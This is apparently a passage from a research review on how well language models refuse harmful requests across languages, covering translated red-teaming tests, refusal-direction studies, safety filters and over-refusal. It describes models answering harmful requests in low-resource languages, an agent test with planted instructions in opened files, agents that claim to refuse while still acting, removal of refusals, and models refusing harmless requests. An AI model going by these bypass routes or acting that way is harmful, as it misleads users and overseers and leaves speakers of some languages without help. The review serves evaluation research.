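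Unsafe answers were concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same for every model. Migone found that the ordering of languages was confounded with degenerate translation, in which the translated text comes out garbled or repetitive. A garbled request might lose the word that would have made the model refuse, or it might draw harmless nonsense. If translation is worst in the families where models seem least safe, the ordering can't show whether poor translation or weaker safety training in those languages is responsible.

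The ranking of languages was not exactly the same for every model, though, and these differences remained under every control Migone applied. Every model receives the same translations, so a bad translation can't by itself explain why one model does worse than another in a given language. The evidence that models differ by language is therefore stronger than the evidence for any list of the most dangerous languages.

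Migone also tried three ways of conditioning on English safety. All three estimate the same quantity from the same responses, yet nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method. A made-up example shows how that can happen. Model A answers 60 of 100 requests safely in English. Model B answers those 60 safely and 35 harder ones as well. In translation, A gives unsafe answers to 15 of its 60 (25%), while B gives unsafe answers to 12 of the same 60 and 21 of the 35 harder ones, or 33 of 95 (34.7%). A has the lower unsafe rate when each model is judged on its own safe requests, but B has the lower rate on the 60 requests that both answered safely in English, at 20% to A's 25%.

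Model B does worse in the first comparison because it was safer in English, which left more difficult requests in its total. A buyer who relied on such a ranking could easily choose the wrong model. The overall range of 21.9% to 44.4% presumably also depends somewhat on the method, but only a very large shift would make the problem disappear.

The October paper has a commercial background and appears to be a fuller analysis of research that Welo Data (2025) announced in a press release. Welo Data is a division of the translation company Welocalize and sells multilingual training data for AI. The announced study covered ten models in 79 languages, with 210,000 pairs of model and prompt, or about 266 requests per model in each language if they were spread evenly. Migone (2026) described the same pattern in almost the same words in a January document for the Web Summit conference in Qatar. If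 the October paper does analyze the same research, the models date from November 2025 or earlier.

A company that sells multilingual training data benefits if customers believe that models lack it, so an independent replication would be useful, especially with newer models. But the paper also includes results that weaken the company's sales pitch, such as the confound with translation and the unstable ranking.

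### Four West African languages

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Igala has about two million speakers and hardly appears in language-technology research. The test runs on the Inspect evaluation framework, and the results date from January 2026.

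With only 14 requests per language, each one moves the refusal rate by seven points. A 35% refusal rate means five refusals out of 14, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 61%. The intervals for the four languages overlap too much to support any ordering, including Faruna's claim that refusals are rarest in the languages with the least text.

A bigger problem is that the requests differed in more than language. The English requests were blunt, while those in African languages, which Faruna wrote directly in each language, presented the same harmful aim as history, folklore or fiction, or in the voice of a traditional authority. Faruna concludes that language matters more than framing, but showing that would require testing the framed requests in English as well, which the study did not do. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the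 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing language and cultural context both separately and together, which would have avoided this problem.

The scoring may have widened the gap further. A program searched each answer for English refusal phrases such as "i cannot" and "apologize", and counted any answer under 20 words as a refusal. A longer refusal written entirely in Yoruba would therefore count as compliance. Faruna acknowledges this weakness. The paper documents one harmful answer in each of the four languages, so not all of the failures are scoring errors.

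Faruna also defines a measure of lost refusals, 1 − R_L ÷ R_EN, where R_L is the refusal rate in the other language and R_EN the rate in English. For Igala this gives 1 − 0.35 ÷ 0.90, or 0.61, but the published value is 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates. The other three languages have the same discrepancy. The refusal rate in Igala is 55 percentage points lower than in English, not 55% lower as claimed.

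*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which also tested Yoruba, reports a different result for Google's models. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash's unsafe-response rate was 7 points lower in Yoruba than in English, and almost the same in Nigerian Pidgin. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Faruna's result for Gemini is worth following up, but the size of the gap is not established.

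### Models that use tools

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading files or sending payments, by calling software tools, so a failure to refuse can do harm directly. In the web-page experiment by Nawal and colleagues, the commercial models refused in 49.1% of their answers with English pages and 43.2% with translated pages. For models of 27 to 31 billion parameters, the share was nearly the same, at 31.6% with English pages and 33.4% with translated pages. With translated pages, 9.0% of the commercial models' answers cited trouble with the language. Such answers are harmless but hardly show a safety judgement.

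Government bodies have begun to test agents across languages too. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore's institute led the half of the project on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. That half used 158 tasks, originally in English and translated into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Native speakers checked the translations. The tools were simulated, so models could attempt transfers without moving real money.

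The exercise used two unnamed agents, a larger closed model and a smaller open one. Its organisers were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the two models scored, which is sensible given how much depends on the scoring rules. There were three sorts of task:

- **Malicious requests**, such as retrieving another person's chat history. The agent passes only if it refuses outright, so partly completing the task is a failure.
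- **Harmless requests with a planted instruction.** A file that the agent opens might contain an order to send away private data. The agent passes if the planted instruction has no effect, and it fails if it refuses the user's harmless request.
- **Harmless requests that are easy to handle unsafely**, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it does the job without causing harm or asks for clarification.

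The last group includes failures of skill. An agent fails if it can't operate the tools, or if it might cause harm because it misunderstood the task. Annotators can mark answers affected by some other technical breakdowns as impossible to assess, but these also lower the pass rate because the published formula divides passes by all tasks. Under these rules, poor Telugu makes an agent look less safe, whereas in a chat test it usually makes a model look safer. Pass rates from the exercise therefore can't be compared directly with the refusal rates of chat models.

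Seah and colleagues also collected measures that help separate skill from safety. Human annotators recorded whether the agent answered in the right language, whether it was coherent, whether it invented details, and whether its words matched its actions. The last measure catches an agent that says it refuses but carries out the harmful task anyway, which a test based only on the final message would count as safe.

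Two judge models, one of which officially supports only English, also graded every task, and the organisers measured how often each judge disagreed with the human annotators. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts while they worked, which probably made them agree with the judges more often, so the disagreement rate likely understates the judges' errors.

### How high refusal rates and large gaps can both be accurate

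The most obvious difference is in the languages tested. Anthropic's refusal test covers six languages other than English, all widely used online, while Migone's covers 78 with little text, so a result from one set may not hold in the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because *ROK-FORTRESS* found only a small average gap in low-resource languages. But it reused the languages of Deng and colleagues, whose low-resource group was Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Each has tens of millions of speakers, and a developer is more likely to have some training data in them than in most of Migone's 78.

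Results also depend on the model and its settings. Migone's models were probably at least a year old when the paper came out, and Faruna tested one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. The system prompt can make a difference even for a single current model. Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher for harmless answers on claude.ai than through the API, in the same seven languages. An outside researcher who uses the API without a system prompt is testing a less protected product than most consumers see.

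Even within English, the choice of prompts can change a model's results by more than some of the reported gaps between languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of Faruna's blunt English requests but scored 0.65 on the English part of *AIR-BENCH Live*. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of the Bengali requests in Gaikwad's small test, but failed to refuse 19.4% of the unsafe Bengali prompts in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*. Part of that difference comes from how each test defines failure, since an answer can be harmless without being a refusal.

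Judge models disagree too, and their errors may be biased in one direction. Nawal and colleagues had their judge model grade a sample of 163 Igbo answers, first directly and then in translation. In translation, 31 answers changed from harmless to harmful and 14 changed the other way, which raised the share graded harmful from 46.6% to 57.1%. A judge that is weak in a language can thus undercount harmful answers in it, whereas Faruna's keyword search would tend to overcount them.

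A model's failure to understand prompts can hide even more of the safety gap between languages. *MSTS* (2025) tested MiniCPM-2.6, an open model that accepts images and text, with prompts translated by people, and native speakers graded the answers. The model gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of prompts in English and an average of 7.5% in ten other languages. But 47.8% of its answers in those languages were safe only because it had not understood the prompt, compared with 5.0% in English. Excluding these accidentally safe answers, the unsafe share is about 3% in English and 14% in the other languages, so the gap grows from 4.5 percentage points to about 11. A test that counts every harmless answer as a success, as Anthropic's does, would miss this. The difference is probably negligible for Fable 5.1 in Korean or French, but accidentally safe answers could make up most of a small model's score in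 Amharic.

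## Why refusal may not carry over from one language to another

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer the same request in Slovenian for several reasons. Its safety training may have included too few Slovenian examples. The request may fail to trigger the internal activity that leads to a refusal in English. The harm may be local, such as a slur that no training example contained. The preference model that scored answers during training may have handled Slovenian too poorly to rank a refusal above a harmful reply. Several reasons can apply at once, and a mistranslated test prompt can be mistaken for any of them. Researchers have tested the shortage of examples most directly, by changing the training data and measuring the effect.

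### Too few examples in the language

In an early study, *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen, Tan and colleagues found that safety training in high-resource languages made models safer, while training in low-resource languages helped very little. They suspected that pretraining was the obstacle, since a model trained on little Hausa text may not learn much from Hausa refusals.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* describes a more detailed experiment using RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer. Language models wrote the requests directly in each language, and the researchers kept a request only if two filter models both labelled it harmful. The researchers started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other developers had already modified to remove refusals,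 and trained them to prefer the refusal in each pair. They repeated this with examples in different languages and tested each trained model on 1,400 new requests per language, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm. The table gives average unsafe-response rates.

| Version of the model | Training pairs | 8B, high-resource languages (%) | 8B, lower-resource languages (%) | 70B, high-resource languages (%) | 70B, lower-resource languages (%) |
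|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's release | – | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |
| Refusals removed | – | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| Retrained in English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Retrained in six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| Retrained in 11 languages without English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| Retrained in all 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

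The high-resource languages are English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The lower-resource ones are Czech, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian, all of which have far more text online than Hausa or Twi.

In the 70B model, training on English examples alone cut harmful answers in the lower-resource languages from 68.7% to 9.1%, so refusal clearly carries over to some extent. The remaining rate varied by language, from 2.1% in Polish to 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages lowered it to 0.7% in Slovak and 1.5% in Slovenian. The English-only and 12-language versions started from the same model and differed only in their training data, so comparing them gives better evidence about causes than comparing finished products.

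In the 8B model, by contrast, English-only training left fewer harmful answers in the lower-resource languages than training in all 12 languages did. According to the paper's text, the 12-language training worked best at both sizes, but its figures show this only for the 70B model. One reason for the 8B result may be that the model stopped answering in the user's language. After English-only training, the share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the model switched to English, it was replying in the language in which it had learned all its new refusals. Similarly, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost always refused with the same English sentence, and it gave harmful answers to at most 2% of the requests in any language. Refusing in English protects a Slovak speaker from a harmful answer but doesn't serve them well.

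The comparison at 70B also mixes up language and quantity, because the 12-language training set is 12 times the size of the English one. A fairer comparison exists only for the 8B model, which the researchers also trained on each language separately, using sets of similar size. In seven of the 11 languages other than English, including Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian, training on English examples left fewer harmful answers than training on examples in the language itself. In Latvian, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of requests after training on English and 8.1% after training on Latvian. Outside the training language, the rate averaged across the other 11 languages was 2.7% for the English-trained model and 22.0% for the Latvian-trained model.

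This fits the finding by Shen and colleagues that models improve less from safety examples in languages they handle poorly. Weaker data is another possible explanation. PolyGuard, one of the two filter models that selected the requests, also helped grade the final answers, but it has no training data in Latvian, Lithuanian, Slovak or Slovenian. The refusals themselves were probably fine, since a manual audit of 1,200 samples across the languages found them all safe and valid.

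So the training data explains a good part of the gap, but the experiment doesn't show that a model needs Slovenian examples to be safe in Slovenian. Showing that would require training the 70B model on about 35,000 English pairs and comparing it with the 12-language version. The retraining may also have revived refusals from Meta's original safety training, in which case a model that never had safety training would gain less. On two other multilingual tests of toxic language, every retrained version ended below 5%, with minor differences between them. The advantage of training in many languages therefore shows up mainly on a test that the researchers built in the same way as the training data.

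Retraining hardly changed the 70B model's exam performance. Its Global MMLU score, averaged over 11 languages, was 72.97 before retraining, 72.88 after English-only training and 72.73 after training in all 12 languages. Its unsafe-response rate fell from 67.9% to 0.5% with the same 12-language training, so a model's safety can change greatly while its exam score barely moves. But not all the damage from retraining showed up in the exam score. When a judge model graded short written answers, the 70B model's correctness typically declined, most of all in the lower-resource languages. Every training pair also began with a harmful request, and neither the exam nor the harmful test requests could show whether the models had started to refuse harmless ones.

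Some evidence suggests that more training examples can help in languages with much less text, but not reliably. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Twi and Wolof, and used it to train two small models. One of them, Tiny Aya Earth, became better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in the African languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right, rose from 75.5 to 86.8 out of 100. Its replies also shifted from muddled text that happened to be harmless towards real refusals. The other model's results depended on the format of the training examples, and one format made its behaviour worse even in English.

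### How a refusal can correspond to a direction

As a model reads a request, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each of its layers. Such a list marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers can average the points for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

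The result, r, points from the harmless average to the harmful one. Researchers call r the refusal direction if a model tends to refuse requests that lie far along it and to answer those that don't.

A made-up example with two dimensions shows how refusal could carry over between languages. Suppose the first number depends on the harm and the second on the language. Harmless English requests average (1, 1) and harmful ones (4, 1), so r is (3, 0). German requests average (1, 5) when harmless and (4, 5) when harmful, so their arrow is also (3, 0). A model that refuses whenever the first number is high would refuse harmful requests in both languages.

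*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that in chat models, a single direction in their activations was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Without it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests lost most of their ability to refuse. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. The direction is therefore part of what causes refusals, not just a side effect of them.

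Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages and measured the refusal direction in each one. The directions were close to parallel. A direction taken from English, German, Chinese or Thai alone controlled refusals in the other languages. Removing it almost eliminated refusals, and strengthening it brought harmful answers close to zero in most languages.

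If the mechanism is shared, the differences between languages need another explanation. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean. Wang and colleagues trace the difference to how clearly a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The model's internal representations of the two groups overlapped more outside English, and the harmful requests that got an answer lay in between. When the researchers shifted those requests towards the refused ones, the models refused nearly all of them, so position along the direction affects whether a model refuses.

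The separation scores support this explanation only in part. Wang and colleagues measured the separation in five languages with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. In Gemma-2-9B, English had the best separation and the fewest harmful answers, followed on both measures by German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. But in Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba had the second-best separation (0.32, against 0.22 for German), and the model answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. In Qwen2.5-7B, Yoruba also had the second-best separation and the highest rate of harmful answers. Wang and colleagues say that the harmful Yoruba requests were tightly bunched, which can raise the score even if they lie close to the harmless ones. That is plausible, but it means the score is unreliable in the languages where a model is least safe.

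### Universal or an illusion?

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reaches what sounds like the opposite conclusion. It examines Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and asks how much of the English refusal direction appears when a request in one of these languages is harmful. If r_EN is the English arrow and r_L the arrow in language L, the measure is

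retained signal = (r_EN · r_L) ÷ (r_EN · r_EN) × 100%,

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A score of 100% means that harmful requests in L shift the model as far along the English direction as harmful English requests do. A negative score means that they shift it the other way. In the two-dimensional example, suppose Hausa requests average (1, 9) when harmless and (1.2, 9) when harmful. The Hausa arrow is (0.2, 0), and the retained signal is 0.6 ÷ 9, or about 7%.

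The real figures were about that low. For literal translations in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language retained less than 10%, and six were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%. Native speakers who read the outputs also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili.

The titles conflict more than the results do. The two studies share only English. The only African language in the study by Wang and colleagues is Yoruba, in which their three main models answered between 56.6% and 82.9% of harmful requests. They call a language "safety-aligned" if a model already refuses reliably in it, so the claim in their title does not cover Yoruba. This makes the claim of universality partly circular, because it is limited to languages where refusal already works. They also warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely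 limited data.

The studies also used different sets of requests. Before calculating each direction, Wang and colleagues dropped harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* describes no such step. Wang and colleagues therefore show what happens inside a model when it tends to refuse, while the African-language study shows how rarely harmful requests produce that tendency. Both findings can be true of the same model, which may have a working refusal mechanism that hardly any harmful Hausa request activates.

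Results in Yoruba offer some support for this reading. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma-2-9B cut harmful answers in Yoruba from 58% to 28%. The effect was weaker than in other languages, but it suggests that the mechanism can work in Yoruba when something activates it. The earlier finding by Aziz and colleagues that models can register harm internally without refusing also offers some support.

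The African-language study goes further and argues against a universal representation of harm, but its evidence for that is weaker. The study acknowledges that it is correlational, because it measures activations without changing them. The models also split Amharic words into so many fragments that the measurements may be distorted. Most importantly, developers don't specifically train open models of this size to be safe in African languages, so a weak signal may only mean that nobody trained the models to refuse in Hausa. The study says that it lacked a moderately resourced language with safety training to use as a control. Thai might have worked, since Llama-3.1-8B answered only 10% of harmful Thai requests in the tests by Wang and colleagues. If Thai retained most of the English signal, the African figures would look very low by comparison, but if it also retained 10% of that signal, the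 measure would be a poor indicator of whether a model refuses.

The internal evidence shows where refusal fails more clearly than why, because a shortage of either training examples or pretraining text could produce the weak signal.

### Harms in local terms

A model trained on American examples may not recognize an insult or a scam that is common only in northern Nigeria. The African-language study tested this by pairing each literal translation with a version that native speakers had rewritten in local terms. The rewriting changed little. The models represented the two versions almost identically, and the average probability that they would begin a standard refusal was 1.05% for the literal version and 1.15% for the local one. (This measure misses refusals in unusual wording or in an unexpected language.)

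Local wording may still matter. The models hardly ever refused the literal versions, so there were almost no refusals for local wording to remove. A fair test needs a model that already refuses reliably in the language.

AfriGuard instead keeps the local content the same and changes the language. Its prompts concern situations in particular African countries, such as ethnic tensions or political grievances. A language model wrote them in English, translation software put them into the local language, and native speakers checked both the scenarios and the translations. A judge model then scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it handled the risk.

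| Model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 |

The local content is the same in both columns, so the language must account for most of Llama's 44-point fall, including how well the model writes in it. Llama's language-quality score fell from 74.1 to 8.4. Azime and colleagues often found replies that gave no help only because they were garbled or incomplete, so these scores are not unsafe-response rates. GPT-5.6 Luna handled the local scenarios well in either language, although the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same developer and may have scored it generously.

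Models had more difficulty with local content when Azime and colleagues asked them to sort the prompts into ten harm categories based partly on African policy work. All F1 scores were below 60. One of the best models, an African-adapted version of Qwen called Sunflower, scored 58 in English and 55 in the African languages. Because this gap is so small, the difficulty probably comes more from the categories than from the language. This is only indirect evidence about refusal, since a model can refuse a request without knowing which category it belongs to.

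### Models that judge other models' answers

Developers often use a preference model, also called a reward model, to score candidate answers during training. A preference model that handles Igbo poorly may rank a fluent harmful answer above a clumsy refusal. Suppose it picks the better answer in a share p of pairs, and every pair changes the model being trained by the same amount. The net push towards better answers is then proportional to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. That value is 0.9 when the preference model is right 95% of the time and 0.2 when it is right 60% of the time, so the same number of examples gives less than a quarter of the push.

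There is little direct evidence that this happens. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which English preference training and English reward models improved safety in other languages, but notes that this work relied heavily on literal translations and on languages with moderate to high resources. Poor ranking cannot explain the results of the RefusEU experiment, because the refusal was always the preferred answer and the training method, direct preference optimization, learns from the pairs without a separate preference model. The English-only 70B model still gave harmful answers to a fifth of the Slovenian requests.

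Researchers have tested filter models, which do a similar job, much more thoroughly. These are separate programs that read a user's request, an assistant's reply or both, and label them safe or unsafe. A business can use one to block harmful replies when its main model fails to refuse a request. This only helps if the filter works in the languages where the main model fails, but developers mostly train filters on translated English data.

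*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for 17 languages, of which Arabic is the only African one. Of the filter's 1.91 million training samples, 1.47 million are machine translations of an English dataset, with safety labels copied from the originals. The rest come from real conversations with chatbots. The 29,000 test samples are also translations. Human annotators checked 50 items per language and gave the translations an average of 81 out of 100. Translation rarely changed whether most annotators considered an item harmful, but individual annotators agreed only moderately with one another about what was harmful.

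The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) claims that its safety filter, Qwen3Guard, supports 119 languages and dialects. Chinese and English make up 48.5% of the filter's training data, 11 other languages make up most of the rest, and all remaining languages together account for 5.6%. The team used machine translation to extend the data to 15 additional languages. For most of the 119, the claim must therefore rest on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned in pretraining. This means inferring safety in a language from competence in it, the same inference that fails for chat models.

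In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested both filters in ten African languages. They started with questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, had written to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for that setting, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The filters had to tell the two apart. The table gives F1 scores for some of the 15 models.

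| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

PolyGuard's scores are steady but poor in every column. If about half the conversations broke the rules, a filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67. The test is somewhat unfair to PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, because both apply fixed categories of harm and can't adapt to local rules. That may explain their low English scores, but not why Qwen3Guard lost half its score when only the language of the conversation changed.

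OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads whatever rules a business gives it, did far better. So did general-purpose models such as Llama 3.3, which had the highest score of all 15 models on African-language conversations with English rules. Most of the stronger models did worse when the rules were also in an African language, and the score of the 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard fell by almost 30 points. A business with a Hausa chatbot should therefore probably keep its filter's rules in English.

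Some of the losses may come from the benchmark's translations. Abdullahi and colleagues translated the test items with Google Translate and filtered them with an automatic quality score, and native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages. The filtering left 435 items in Swahili but only 39 in Nyanja.

Filters can also fail in Arabic and Hindi, which have far more text than these languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard on hate speech in 11 languages, using cases that native speakers had written or validated. Among hateful statements without slurs or explicit insults, Qwen3Guard's 8B version missed 8.6% in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters. PolyGuard missed 0.7% in English, but it also flagged 61% of harmless statements that resembled hate. In Arabic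 it missed 15.9% and flagged 69% of the harmless ones. Neither filter was designed to moderate hate speech, and the researchers work for or advise a company that develops a different kind of moderation system, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

The number of training examples alone doesn't easily explain the Arabic result. Arabic makes up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training data and German 3.0%, yet the filter missed 15.9% of this kind of hate in German, a quarter of its rate in Arabic. It missed 10.0% in Dutch, one of the minor languages that together make up 5.6% of the data. The test cases differ between languages, which may account for some of this. Translated training data may also teach a filter to recognize English hate in Arabic words but little about how Arabic speakers express hate.

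## Refusing harmless requests

A chat model can have a low unsafe-response rate in a language because it refuses almost every request, much like a filter that flags most harmless statements along with the hateful ones. Such a model would be of little use to people who speak that language.

### Two errors and the trade-off between them

The unsafe-response rate covers only harmful requests and the over-refusal rate only harmless ones, so neither can be worked out from the other. Here are made-up results for one model in two languages:

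| | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Language A | 5 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Language B | 5 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

If a pharmacy's customers ask its assistant 1,000 harmless questions about medicines each week, it refuses about 40 if they ask in language A and 400 if they ask in language B. A test with only harmful requests would give the two languages the same score.

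Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses anything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the model more cautious, so it gives fewer harmful answers but refuses more harmless requests. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap more in one language, both kinds of error can increase. Measuring both error rates therefore helps to distinguish a model that is more cautious in a language from one that is worse at recognising harm in it.

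Models that refuse more harmful requests also seem to refuse more harmless ones. *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that would shift power between people, notes this tendency across models in earlier tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes a similar effect within single models. Four open models were given cues that they were either in ordinary use or under evaluation. Across six languages, the evaluation cue raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4.3–8.6% to 7.8–12.0%. Refusals of harmful prompts rose more, so the extra caution was partly selective.

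Anthropic now pools its results across seven languages, but its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives both error rates for each language. The table shows unsafe-response rates, calculated from Anthropic's harmless-response rates.

| Language | Opus 4.6, unsafe responses (%) | Opus 4.6, over-refusal (%) | Mythos Preview, unsafe responses (%) | Mythos Preview, over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
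| English | 1.63 | 0.39 | 2.36 | 0.03 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.57 | 2.47 | 0.08 |
| French | 0.84 | 0.61 | 2.22 | 0.04 |
| Korean | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.99 | 0.08 |
| Arabic | 0.29 | 1.09 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| Hindi | 0.41 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 0.06 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers most often in English, where it also refused harmless requests least often. In Arabic and Hindi it gave fewer harmful answers and refused more harmless requests, which looks like extra caution rather than a failure to understand. Mythos Preview showed almost no differences between languages.

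These rates are very low, but the harmless requests were easy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that the older Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.08% of the standard harmless requests and 8.50% of a harder set. The harder set is only in English, so it can't show whether a model that rarely refuses easy requests in Hindi also rarely refuses difficult ones.

The consumer system prompt that made Claude Fable 5.1 safer also made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic found no over-refusals through the API and a rate of 0.34% on claude.ai, both pooled over the seven languages.

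### Who pays more for safety?

Safety training can make an answer vaguer or less complete without producing a refusal. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tried to measure this wider loss of helpfulness. The study compared four open models with modified versions of the same models that rarely refuse. Both versions answered the same harmless prompts, and a judge model picked the more helpful answer. Both versions share the model's weaknesses in a language such as Thai, so those weaknesses should largely cancel out in the comparison.

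Yoon and colleagues define the safety cost in a language L as

Cost_L = P(the judge prefers the modified version's answer, given language L).

At 50% the two versions are equally helpful. The prompts came from three collections of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). GPT-4o translated 100 from each collection into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The table gives the average safety cost over the three collections.

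| Safety cost (%) | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.5 | 28.4 | 50.1 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 33.6 | 34.0 | 44.1 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 37.6 | 40.0 | 51.9 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 36.9 | 41.4 | 54.7 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 37.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 38.6 | 40.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| Average gap to English (points) | +19.3 | +10.9 | +0.6 | −10.3 |

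Yoon and colleagues write in their abstract that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost. That is true for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama's results are mixed and Qwen3's cost is highest in English. They attribute Qwen3's result to safety mechanisms that fail to engage outside English. Their safety test supports this explanation in Korean, where Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 10.2% of harmful requests, compared with 6.7% in English. It doesn't support it in Thai, where the rate was also 6.7%.

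Refusals account for most of the loss in the hardest of the three collections. Gemma refused 22% of those prompts in English, 33% in Korean and 53% in Vietnamese. Qwen2.5 refused 12% in English and 25% in Korean, although its unsafe-response rates in the two languages were almost the same (6.7% and 6.0%). This is a real but milder example of the difference between languages A and B.

Refusals were rarer in the other two collections, and most of the loss came from less useful answers. Some of these losses are slight. In one published example about testing security cameras, the released model listed 10 checks, the modified one listed 14, and the judge preferred the longer list.

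Yoon and colleagues also report that most of the languages face a "double penalty" of more refusals of harmless requests and weaker protection, but their published figures show both in only 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language. They measure protection by how far the unsafe-response rate falls between the modified version of a model and the released one, which can mislead. By this measure, Qwen2.5 is less protected in Thai than in English because its rate fell by 56.8 points instead of 59.4, even though the released model gave harmful answers to only 3.2% of Thai requests, compared with 6.7% of English ones. Llama in Vietnamese is a more convincing example of the double penalty. It gave about twice as many harmful answers as in English (16.2% against 7.9%) and refused about twice as many harmless requests in the hardest collection (19% against 10%).

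The claim that the gap widens as a language's resources shrink is also weaker than it sounds. It is based on the size of each difference regardless of direction, so Qwen3's lower figures outside English count as if they were higher. Across the other three models, the average gap to English was smallest in Chinese (5.2 points) and largest in Ukrainian (15.3). But French, which has far more text online than Thai, had a slightly larger gap (11.7 points against 10.8).

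### Is the modified version a fair baseline?

A perfect baseline would be the same model trained in the same way but without the safety examples. A model that has lost its refusals may still have other effects of safety training, and it may also be damaged.

Llama shows the first problem. Its modified version gave harmful answers to only about a third of harmful requests, compared with more than 80% for the modified Gemma. Much of Llama's tendency to refuse evidently survived the modification, so the comparison may understate the drawbacks of safety training in any language. The small gap between English and other languages in Llama is therefore weak evidence that those drawbacks are evenly shared.

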